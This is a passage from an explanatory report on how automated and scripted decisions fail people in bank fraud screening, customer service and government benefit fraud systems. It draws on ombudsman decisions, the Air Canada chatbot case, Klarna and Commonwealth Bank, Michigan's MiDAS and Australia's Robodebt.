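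Suppose Haddad's bank restricts his account after the money from the flat arrives. His card fails in a shop and he phones the bank. The employee who answers can see that the account is restricted but may be unable to read the investigator's notes or lift the restriction.

The employee may also have to keep quiet because suspicious activity reports are confidential. *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, explains that a bank with suspicions about an account must report it to the National Crime Agency and keep the funds frozen until it gets clearance. Staff can't reassure only the customers who haven't been reported, because the others could then infer that they had been. The safest reply is to tell every caller that the account is under review.

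Secrecy is useful because a real launderer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy evidence. But it also stops an innocent customer from helping to resolve the bank's doubts. Haddad could show the bank the contract for the sale of the flat, but he doesn't know that the payment for the flat is the one it doubts. New British rules on notice and explanations have exemptions for financial crime, so they may not help him.

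A freeze of this kind can last for months. In one case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, HSBC restricted a customer's account on 9 December 2025 and wrote on 13 March that it had decided to close the account. The adjudicator acknowledged the inconvenience but did not recommend upholding the complaint.

Even a customer who learns the reason and disproves it can lose the account. NatWest told another Channel Islands customer, Mr R, that it could not keep him because he lived in a high-risk country, but he had only sent money there. According to the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, the bank apologised, explained that a large payment had added a high-risk marker to his account, and indicated that it could reverse the closure if he proved his address. He sent the documents, but NatWest then said it would close the account anyway unless he raised his balance to £250,000. An adjudicator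 sided with Mr R.

#### The fraud marker

The most lasting damage can come from a shared database. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, lets member firms record a marker against someone they believe has committed fraud, and other members see it when that person applies for an account or a loan. The marker does not appear on an ordinary credit report, so the customer has to ask Cifas for their data to find it, which few people would think to do before something goes wrong. Which? points out that customers who don't know about the marker may keep applying and damage their credit score with each rejection.

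Cifas requires more for a marker than the suspicion that justifies a report to the authorities. *DRN-5583404*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, sets out the standard. The bank needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud, and evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". If a customer received stolen money, the bank needs strong evidence that they were knowingly dishonest. It should also have given the customer a chance to explain.

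#### Ms M and the £800

Ms M had an account with Monzo, an app-based bank. In January 2022 she received a payment of £800, and in February the sending bank reported it to Monzo as fraudulent. Monzo reviewed her account, gave notice on 16 February that it was closing the account, and returned the remaining money. She objected and sent details of a car sale, which she said explained the payment. Monzo recorded a marker against her at Cifas for misusing the account, without telling her.

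The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5910852* reports that Ms M then asked Monzo, in 2022, for the data it held on her and got no reply. In March 2025, while buying a home, she discovered the marker, which had been in place for three years, and the purchase stalled. She complained, and in May Monzo removed the marker and admitted that it should have obtained more evidence before recording it.

Monzo then raised its compensation offer to £350 and later to £500, but Ms M wanted £2,500 for the harm to her finances, health and reputation. The ombudsman, Chandni Green, found a clear link between the marker and the delay to the house purchase. She did not find enough evidence that the marker had made Ms M's borrowing more expensive or was the only cause of her ill health, because both could have had other causes. She upheld the complaint and set compensation at £500. She also found that Monzo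 had not broken any rules by keeping the marker secret.

The process failed Ms M at several points. Monzo treated another bank's report as proof that she had been dishonest, when it could show at most that the money was tainted. Her data request went unanswered, so she missed an early chance to discover the marker. By the time she learned of it, she had to prove what harm it had done her over three years, even though a lender that rejects an application may never say that a marker was the reason.

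The Financial Ombudsman Service ruled that Monzo lacked the evidence to call Ms M a fraudster, but it did not rule that she was innocent. It also did not say whether software or an employee had recorded the marker. If an employee did, the case is an example of over-reliance on another bank's allegation, which can do the same damage as over-reliance on a score.

Other banks have made similar errors. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, Think Money admitted in 2025 that it had wrongly marked a customer for a false application three years earlier, and offered £150. Rippengale (2025), in *DRN-5946650*, ordered Santander to pay £200 and remove a marker that had made it hard for a customer to remortgage. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264* describes how Cynergy Bank refused an applicant, then mistakenly marked him, but removed the marker after two months.

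### What the complaints can show

The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures and restrictions in 2023/24, up from 2,281 three years earlier. It upheld 36 percent of those it resolved, compared with 27 percent or less in each of the three previous years, according to the Treasury Committee (2024), a committee of MPs. Complaints about closures involving financial-crime concerns or politically exposed people rose from 243 to 705 over the same period.

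The 36 percent uphold rate doesn't measure how often banks close accounts wrongly. Only people with a grievance complain, and the ombudsman can uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice, even if it had good reason to close the account. The rate is also not unusual, since the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 34 percent of all complaints in 2024/25 and 30 percent in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

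The 705 complaints amount to about one for every 580 financial-crime exits that year, but this low rate doesn't show that the banks were right. Many of the customers who didn't complain may have been guilty and known it. Some will have opened an account elsewhere and forgotten about the closure, and others may not have known that they could complain.

Some complainants do not deserve to win. In *DRN-5583404*, Miss R first told Monzo that a stranger had sent her money in exchange for cash in a café abroad, then told the ombudsman that it was a gift from someone she knew. She had no evidence for either story, and the ombudsman left the marker in place. She said that other banks had refused her or closed her accounts because of it. That is how the system should work if she was dishonest, but it is a serious injustice if she was telling the truth. Part of Monzo's evidence was confidential, so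 she could not answer it.

Mr B, a customer of Cynergy Bank, also lost his complaint without seeing all the evidence the ombudsman considered. He disputed several transactions and withdrawals, and the ombudsman decided that he had most likely made them himself. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5562713* records that an employee wrongly promised him a refund when the matter should have gone to another team, and that the bank failed to make promised calls. Mr B said that he could not open another account and was using a friend's.

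In one case, an employee wrongly overrode the software. Someone at the Co-operative Bank typed the wrong details while closing Mr S's empty savings account, and moved £2,583.32 of another customer's savings into his current account. The next day he tried to send £2,583 to an account elsewhere, and the bank's fraud system stopped the payment. When he phoned, a fraud adviser assumed that the money came from his own savings and released it. Checking the savings account, which had held nothing since May, would have shown the adviser that it didn't. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5431487* concluded that Mr S most likely knew that the money wasn't his, and allowed the bank to keep its marker against him.

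### Freezes abroad

The clearest evidence of large-scale harm from automated screening comes from the United States. In 2022 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The filter's errors were only part of the problem, because the bank had chosen to freeze all of a customer's money there over one suspicious deposit. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022) criticises the bank for doing this when "lesser restraints were available".

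In an order of July 2022, the regulator alleged that another American bank, Bank of America, had frozen accounts holding unemployment benefits because of an inaccurate fraud program. JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank* reports that the bank agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *What We Can Learn from the CFPB's Record $3.7 Billion Judgment*, by the consultancy Klaros, compares the Bank of America and Wells Fargo remedies. Bank of America could no longer freeze an account solely because of an automated filter, while Wells Fargo could no longer freeze one if holding a single payment would be enough to prevent further fraud. The Wells Fargo remedy also limits the harm from human mistakes.

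Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, is suing Bank of America to recover his money and win protections for other customers. Place (2026) reported in October, in *Frozen or stolen?*, that Horn says the bank suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 inside, nearly ruining the business, and that he still could not get the money 18 months later. These are his allegations, and they don't establish whether a filter or an employee made the decision.

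In September 2026 India's central bank proposed a narrower freeze for suspected cyber fraud. The Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* reports that, under the draft, a bank would hold only the disputed sum. The customer would have 20 days to show that the payment was legitimate, and the bank would have 10 days to examine the evidence. If the customer did not reply or the bank remained unconvinced, the case would go to the police, who would have 30 days to obtain a formal order. Without that order, the bank could not hold the money indefinitely.

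The rules would probably apply from April 2027. They would also require banks to use AI to look for unusual transfers of 1,000 rupees or more, a threshold low enough to catch many innocent payments. Under such a scheme, Haddad might well face more alerts than he does now. But he would know which payment the bank doubted, could send the bank the contract, and could spend his salary in the meantime.

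## What went wrong when customer service was automated?

Companies automated customer service around the most common requests. Routine calls became cheaper and often quicker, but people with unusual problems reached a system that couldn't help them, or an employee who could only repeat what the system showed. Some firms have since brought back human agents, though usually fewer than the headlines suggested.

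### From a book club to a bank counter

People were complaining about automated customer service before the catchphrase "computer says no" existed. In September 1965 the American magazine *Analog* published "Computers Don't Argue", a short story by Gordon R. Dickson told entirely through letters. A book club sends Walter Child a damaged copy of Kipling's *Kim*, priced at $4.98. He returns it and asks for a replacement, but the club sends him Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead. He returns that too, but the automated bills keep coming, and the club passes the debt to a collection agency.

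A court enters a judgment against Child for $15.66. A punch-card error then swaps the sum and the statute number, which turns the debt into an offence under Statute 1566. No such statute exists, so the record is changed to Statute 1567, which covers kidnapping. The supposed victim is a child named Robert Louis Stevenson. A judge asks whether the victim was harmed and is correctly told that he is dead, but the reply leaves out the date of death. The court sentences Child to death, and a routing error delays the governor's pardon until it is too late.

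People handle Child's case at several stages. His lawyer believes him, and the prison warden offers to let him escape. The story is satire, but it shows a realistic failure, in which each office treats the previous office's record as fact. Monzo did much the same when it accepted another bank's report as proof that Ms M was a fraudster.

"Computer says no" was the title, in German, of part of a 1970 East German film, and the American police series *Hill Street Blues* used the phrase in 1981. It became a British catchphrase in 2004 through the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*. Carol Beer, a bank worker played by David Walliams, types each customer's request into her computer, answers "Computer says no" however reasonable it is, and shrugs if the customer asks her to try something else.

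The bank in the sketch still has a person at the counter, but she exercises no discretion, so her presence doesn't help the customer. It's unclear from the sketch whether she can't do more or won't. The difference matters in a real bank because a kinder employee would change little if the job carried no authority, and more authority wouldn't help if she didn't use what she already had. Some of the staff who met the FCA's mystery shoppers had a third problem, since they apparently didn't know what alternatives they could offer.

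### Menus, scripts and timers

A phone menu, or interactive voice response system, plays recorded options and directs the call based on the caller's choices. Two levels of four options each can sort calls into sixteen kinds. Some callers never need an employee, because software can read out a balance. Others go straight to the right team, so the bank doesn't pay someone to ask what the call is about and then transfer it. According to the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), banks adopted these systems as they grew, to direct calls and cut costs.

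The menu's designer has to guess what callers will want. Karim Haddad, whose bank has restricted his account after the sale of his mother's flat, might hear options for balances, lost cards, payments and loans. If he chooses payments, he may reach somebody who can replace a card or trace a transfer but cannot lift a restriction. Many menus also ask for an account number first, but an applicant the bank has just refused doesn't have one.

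A script guides the employee as a menu guides the caller, setting out which questions to ask, which answers to expect and what to do after each. Firms can put new staff on the phones after a short training, and callers get consistent answers. But the CFPB warns that highly scripted employees, like chatbots, may recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words. If Haddad says that his card isn't working, the script might lead the employee to issue a new card, which would fail in the same shop.

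Many call centres also set a target for the average length of an employee's calls. Suppose the target is six minutes, and an employee takes nineteen routine calls of five minutes each and one from Haddad that needs forty. The average is 6.75 minutes, so the employee misses the target. If the employee instead transfers Haddad after three minutes, the average drops to 4.9 and the employee meets the target, but nobody has solved Haddad's problem. When he rings back, the centre can count it as a new call.

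All three devices suit the other nineteen callers, which is why firms keep them. Even a small saving on each call can add up. The CFPB quotes savings of $8 billion a year from chatbots, or about 70 cents per conversation, but this figure comes from a market research firm's 2017 forecast of savings by 2022. Such figures also leave out the customer's time, which costs the firm nothing.

Callers have looked for ways around automated phone systems. In 2005 Paul English, an American software entrepreneur, published a list of which keys to press to reach a person at various companies, and it grew into the website GetHuman. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 80 percent of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, and 78 percent then needed a person. The figures come from a 2022 magazine article, and the CFPB doesn't say who took part, so they are weak evidence of how common this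 frustration is.

### Bank chatbots and "doom loops"

By 2022 the ten largest American commercial banks all had chatbots, and about 98 million people used a bank's chatbot that year. Much of the industry still used simple chatbots, which follow a decision tree or look for keywords and then give a preset reply. Some banks had begun to move to large language models, which compose their own replies.

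The CFPB uses the term "doom loop" for a conversation that repeats the same unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach an employee. In one case, a debt collector demanded money from a person who said they didn't owe it. The phone line asked for account details, and the online chat told them to log in, but they had no account. A credit card customer whose payment was due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

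In another complaint, a lender could not open the credit report of a customer refinancing a home. An automated line confirmed that the report was not frozen, but the customer and the mortgage company then spent two weeks trying to reach a person who could explain why it still wouldn't open. The software was repeating the record whose accuracy was in doubt. The CFPB makes this criticism generally, and it would apply equally to a chatbot that told Haddad his account was restricted because the system showed a restriction.

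These are customers' own accounts, which the regulator chose to illustrate a problem, and the report gives no figure for how often it happens. Machines were not clearly to blame in every case. One customer described a chat with three successive "agents", who may well have been people, and at least two of them failed to open a promised dispute.

The report is also more than three years old, and the CFPB's website now marks its announcement as archived. A current language model would understand Haddad however he phrased his question, which removes one cause of doom loops. But he still couldn't use his card unless the bank had given the chatbot, or the employee it transfers him to, the power to lift restrictions.

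*CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support* (Willing, 2026) reports more recent figures from research commissioned by ArvatoConnect, which sells customer service to other firms. In that research, 35 percent of vulnerable customers said they could reach a human adviser only after significant effort, and 15 percent could not reach one at all. ArvatoConnect benefits if banks worry about this, and Willing doesn't give the sample size.

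Customers can't easily avoid the banks that do this worst. The CFPB notes that people choosing a bank don't see how hard it will be to reach a human, and find out only when something goes wrong. A bank that pays for good support therefore gets less credit for it than for a visible benefit, such as a better interest rate.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling.

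Moffatt bought full-price flights in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could correct the chatbot. The airline would not refund the difference but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

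The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada could not explain why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

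The tribunal never established that Air Canada's chatbot made up a policy, though press reports often describe it that way. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The answer might have come from a language model, or an employee might have written it in advance and got the rule wrong. The source of the error made no difference to liability, but it matters for prevention, because the airline could correct a wrong preset answer once for everybody, whereas a language model might make a different mistake next time.

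After the chatbot's mistake, the airline made a second one by not paying Moffatt the refund. By February, an employee had the screenshot and understood what had happened, and Moffatt had sent the refund form and a death certificate. Either that employee had no power to pay or somebody decided not to. Moffatt won the money about fifteen months after the flight.

### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, was once the best-known example of a firm replacing customer service staff with AI. In 2024 it said its chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 employees, and much faster. That December it said it had hired nobody for a year.

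In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna would now recruit so that customers could always reach a person. He didn't publish figures on what had got worse.

Klarna's return to human agents was smaller than it sounded. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the company had by then taken on two freelance agents, in a pilot that let them choose their hours. It was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said that "we're very much still AI-first". ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Klarna's plan as basic support from AI, with human staff as a premium service. If "premium" means that customers pay extra, the plan would be hard to reconcile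 with the promise that anyone can reach a person.

Klarna's chatbot may not have been the main problem. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it quoted the company's documents accurately, invented nothing and passed him quickly to a human. He called it a filter in front of customer support. If this one person's test was typical, the software handled the easy part adequately, and the quality of the service depended on how many human agents were available to take over.

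Klarna has not retreated from automation since. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release of 17 November, announces an AI assistant that finds and buys products and handles other chores through WhatsApp and iMessage. The assistant is a shopping product, so the announcement is not evidence of how many people now handle customer complaints at Klarna.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

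The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, put an AI "voice bot" on its enquiry line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asked callers what they needed and sent them to a suitable specialist, as a phone menu does. In late July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

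Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and let the 45 employees choose between staying and leaving with a payment. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

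The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but it didn't say that the bot had served callers badly or confirm that calls had gone up. The union had an obvious interest in saying they had, although the bank's reversal makes the union's account more believable.

The bank's own figures were weak grounds for the cuts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about nine per working day for each of the 45 employees, which seems few for a full-time job unless the calls were very long. The contact centre took about 50,000 calls a day in 2026. If it was similarly busy in 2025, the fall was less than 1 percent, and ordinary weekly variation could easily produce or hide a change of that size.

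The bank has since automated more. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, describes a platform that handles over two million conversations a month. A central program identifies what the customer wants and routes the request. A chatbot answers simple questions, while regulated matters, such as a disputed payment that may be fraud, follow a fixed procedure. If a customer's words suggest vulnerability, the program passes the customer to a specialist with a summary, so that the conversation needn't start again. CommBank, as the bank now brands itself, says it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels.

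The bank counted 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 as resolved in the messaging channel. Tarre doesn't explain how the bank tells a customer whose problem is solved from one who has given up. The figure also covers only people who were using self-service, so it doesn't show what share of all customers software can satisfy.

Willing reports that in June the bank also announced 140 million Australian dollars for its branches and for better links between branch, phone and online service, including extra staff to cut waiting times. Yet by September it had cut more than 1,000 jobs in the year, according to the union's count in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Most of the cuts that the article identifies were in technology, and the bank says that over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles, so the total doesn't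 measure how many call-centre workers AI has replaced.

NAB, another Australian bank, is cutting jobs in its technology, risk and compliance divisions. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Ed Husic, who chairs a parliamentary committee, had described these cuts as "frankly disturbing". His committee called the heads of the four largest banks to hearings in November 2026, partly over cuts linked to AI and to moving work abroad. The article doesn't say how many of the NAB jobs were in compliance or whether software will do the work.

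### What Gartner found and what it predicts

Gartner, a consultancy that sells research and advice to managers, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. In the survey, 87 percent said that a company using generative AI for customer service must also offer a way to reach a person, but 50 percent said that companies were easier to deal with when they used it. The two answers are compatible, since a customer can be happy to change an address with a chatbot and still want a person when money goes missing.

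The Gartner (2026) survey also asked people unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. Gartner advises firms not to make AI a compulsory first step for every issue. It says that people who have to fail with a chatbot several times before they reach an employee are less likely to try the chatbot again.

The effect on customer service staff seems less dramatic than the news stories suggest. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service managers worldwide in September and October 2025. In the results that Gartner (2026) released in April, 31 percent had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by early 2027, while 85 percent were giving their staff additional duties. In an earlier release, only 20 percent had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and most said that their numbers were steady. That is hard to reconcile with the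 April release, in which 63 percent were gradually cutting frontline staff by not replacing people who left. The questions may have been worded differently, or the managers may not have attributed those departures to AI.

In its best-known claim on the subject, Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. It is too early to confirm the forecast, and the different titles will make it hard to check. It also covers only companies that made such cuts. If they are a fifth of firms, as in the survey, about one firm in ten would rehire even if the forecast is correct.

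Gartner's clients are firms deciding how to combine AI with staff, so it has a commercial reason to conclude that the combination needs careful planning. Its numbers may still be right, but they come from managers describing their own departments, so they don't independently measure how well customers are served.

### Where automation helped

A customer who wants to check a balance at three in the morning is better off with a chatbot than with a call centre that opens at eight. The CFPB accepts that chatbots can be useful for basic enquiries. Companies that use more capable ones report response times about 40 percent shorter and higher customer satisfaction, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The companies reported these results themselves, but removing the queue for simple requests probably does save people time.

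The evidence is stronger for AI that helps employees than for AI that replaces them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during a conversation, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour.

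New and less skilled agents gained most, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant did little for the most experienced. A likely reason is that it passed on what the best agents already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, suggests that such tools can even disrupt top performers' work.

Summaries of the study differ on how it affected customers. An early version found that customers' mood improved, but *Generative AI in Action* describes the version published in 2025 as finding little average change in satisfaction or in the share of problems solved. If that description is right, the employer got faster work of about the same quality. This is still a benefit, and it counts against the claim that AI necessarily makes customer service worse.

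In that study, a customer with an odd problem was already talking to a person, whereas Moffatt and the people caught in the doom loops the CFPB described had to get past the software first. The same language model could be used in either position, but the results for the assistant don't show that a chatbot in front of the staff would do as well.

### What carries over to compliance

Haddad's inheritance is the compliance equivalent of the forty-minute call. Software can deal cheaply with customers whose income is a monthly salary, but a person has to spend time on his file, and a target for alerts closed per hour would discourage that. Moffatt's case suggests that contact with a person isn't enough. The reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome and a reason to use it.

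The productivity gains are harder to carry over to compliance screening. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a support agent will often ring back, which exposes the mistake, but the real Kareem Hadad won't report that a reviewer wrongly closed an alert on him. A tool that let reviewers close 14 percent more alerts per hour could therefore look as successful as the customer support tool while reviewers were making more mistakes.

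Commonwealth Bank found out within weeks that it had misjudged its staffing, because its phone staff could see the calls coming in. A bank that refuses too many applicants gets no such warning, because those applicants don't appear in any queue. The bank may notice only that it has fewer customers who need expensive checks. It also has less reason to win the applicants back than Air Canada had to keep a passenger, and they have no ticket or refund to dispute.

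Secrecy also rules out some of the remedies. A public list of ways to get past transaction monitoring would help launderers, while a similar list for phone menus does little harm. Klarna can promise that a person will explain any refund decision, but Haddad's bank can't promise to explain a restriction.

The biggest difference is that a customer service failure is easier to get around. A caller who gets nowhere can ring again and may reach a more helpful employee, or can switch to another company. If a false sanctions match leads one bank to refuse Haddad, he can apply to another, but that bank will compare the same name with the same list, so every bank he tries may refuse him.

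## What happened when governments automated fraud decisions?

In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, automated fraud checks led officials to demand money from large numbers of people who had committed no fraud. Banks rarely have to publish their mistakes, but these governments had to answer to courts, auditors and public inquiries. Michigan re-examined its fraud findings and published separate error rates for those made by computer alone and those involving staff. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but still very high.

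The people accused also had nowhere else to go, since an unemployed person in Michigan, for example, can claim from only one agency.

### How Michigan turned a mismatch into fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what employers reported. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains what happened when the two differed.

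MiDAS first sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules treated the claimant as having committed intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant said the false information was unintentional.

The software then billed claimants for repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A claimant who neither appealed within 30 days nor paid could lose tax refunds and then part of their wages.

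Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess it. A mismatch shows at most that the agency may have paid too much, and a missing answer may only mean that the claimant never saw the question. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not replied. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming, which was careless but isn't evidence of fraud.

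Some of the mismatches were artificial. An earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, describes the plaintiffs' account of "income-spreading", in which the software divided a person's wages for a three-month quarter equally among the weeks. Someone who lost a job halfway through therefore appeared to have worked the whole quarter while claiming benefits.

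One notice accused another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, of earning exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so she may well have owed money. But the weekly figure was an average, so it could not show which weeks she had worked.

### What the state found when it looked again

In August 2017 the agency finished re-examining 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

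| How the agency had decided | Findings re-examined | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

Together these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the cases, which matches the total in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the review was right, 15 percent of the fraud findings made without an investigator were correct, compared with 56 percent of those made with one. The error rate was roughly half as high when an investigator took part, but the agency still could not defend more than two in five of those findings.

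Press reports often give a higher error rate for the computer, 93 percent. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016). The 85 percent figure is the better estimate because it covers many more cases.

Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the comparison between the two groups is not an experiment. If the agency referred the most doubtful cases, the investigators did better than the 44 percent suggests, and if it referred the most obvious frauds, they did worse.

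A reversal also doesn't mean that the agency had paid the right amount. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but someone overpaid by mistake is still a false positive if the accusation is fraud.

The agency's other decisions were not very reliable either. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all the agency decisions they reviewed. Doubtful decisions are more likely to be appealed, and appeals often bring out new facts, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 44 percent. It does suggest that having this agency's staff make a decision didn't guarantee a good one.

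### Why investigators missed so much

The best explanation comes from interim figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May the agency had re-examined 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Excluding those cases, the agency reversed only about 20 percent of the findings.

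An investigator who checked the averaging would have found that the division was correct. Staff used the same "logic trees" as the software, flow charts that led from facts such as an unanswered questionnaire to a finding of fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the charts compelled the result whether an employee or the software applied them. A second review under those rules could correct only mistakes in following the charts, so any error in the charts themselves would remain.

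Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.

It's also unclear how much staff did in some of the cases counted as having "staff involvement". An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the plaintiffs. An employee had opened her cases, but the computer record labelled the later steps "batch", which meant that MiDAS had taken them automatically, within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted many cases like hers as the work of investigators, the 44 percent partly reflects decisions the software made. The number of cases in the staff-involvement group also changed, from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August.

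CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software, which would have given those with long queues a reason to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh. Given the later reversals, their reluctance looks like sound judgement. The agency went further than CSG had advised and let the software decide many cases alone.

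Compensation came much more slowly than the accusations. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement.

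Michigan Public (2023) reports that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but that the settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves. In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dismissed the claims of Cahoo and the other remaining plaintiffs against two agency supervisors because the procedures in their cases had not broken any clearly established law.

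### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the same averaging mistake with a whole year's income. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The department divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money if they failed to.

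Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. From January to June she has no job, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

1. The department divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. It infers that she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported nothing.
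3. On that income, her benefit should have been A$50 (A$500 minus half of A$900), so she appears to have received A$450 too much.
4. Over 13 fortnights, this becomes a debt of A$5,850.

The student has no real debt. Her tax record is accurate, she told the truth and the division is correct, but the calculation assigns half of her wages to months when she earned nothing.

Averaging works for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often don't. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The law also required the department to use a person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

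#### From lead to debt

Before Robodebt, the department had matched its records with tax data but treated a mismatch as a lead to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the inquiry's report as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They contacted recipients, read the files and used legal powers to get information from employers. The main change under Robodebt, according to another extract published by Self-Employed Australia, was that the tax figure was enough to raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

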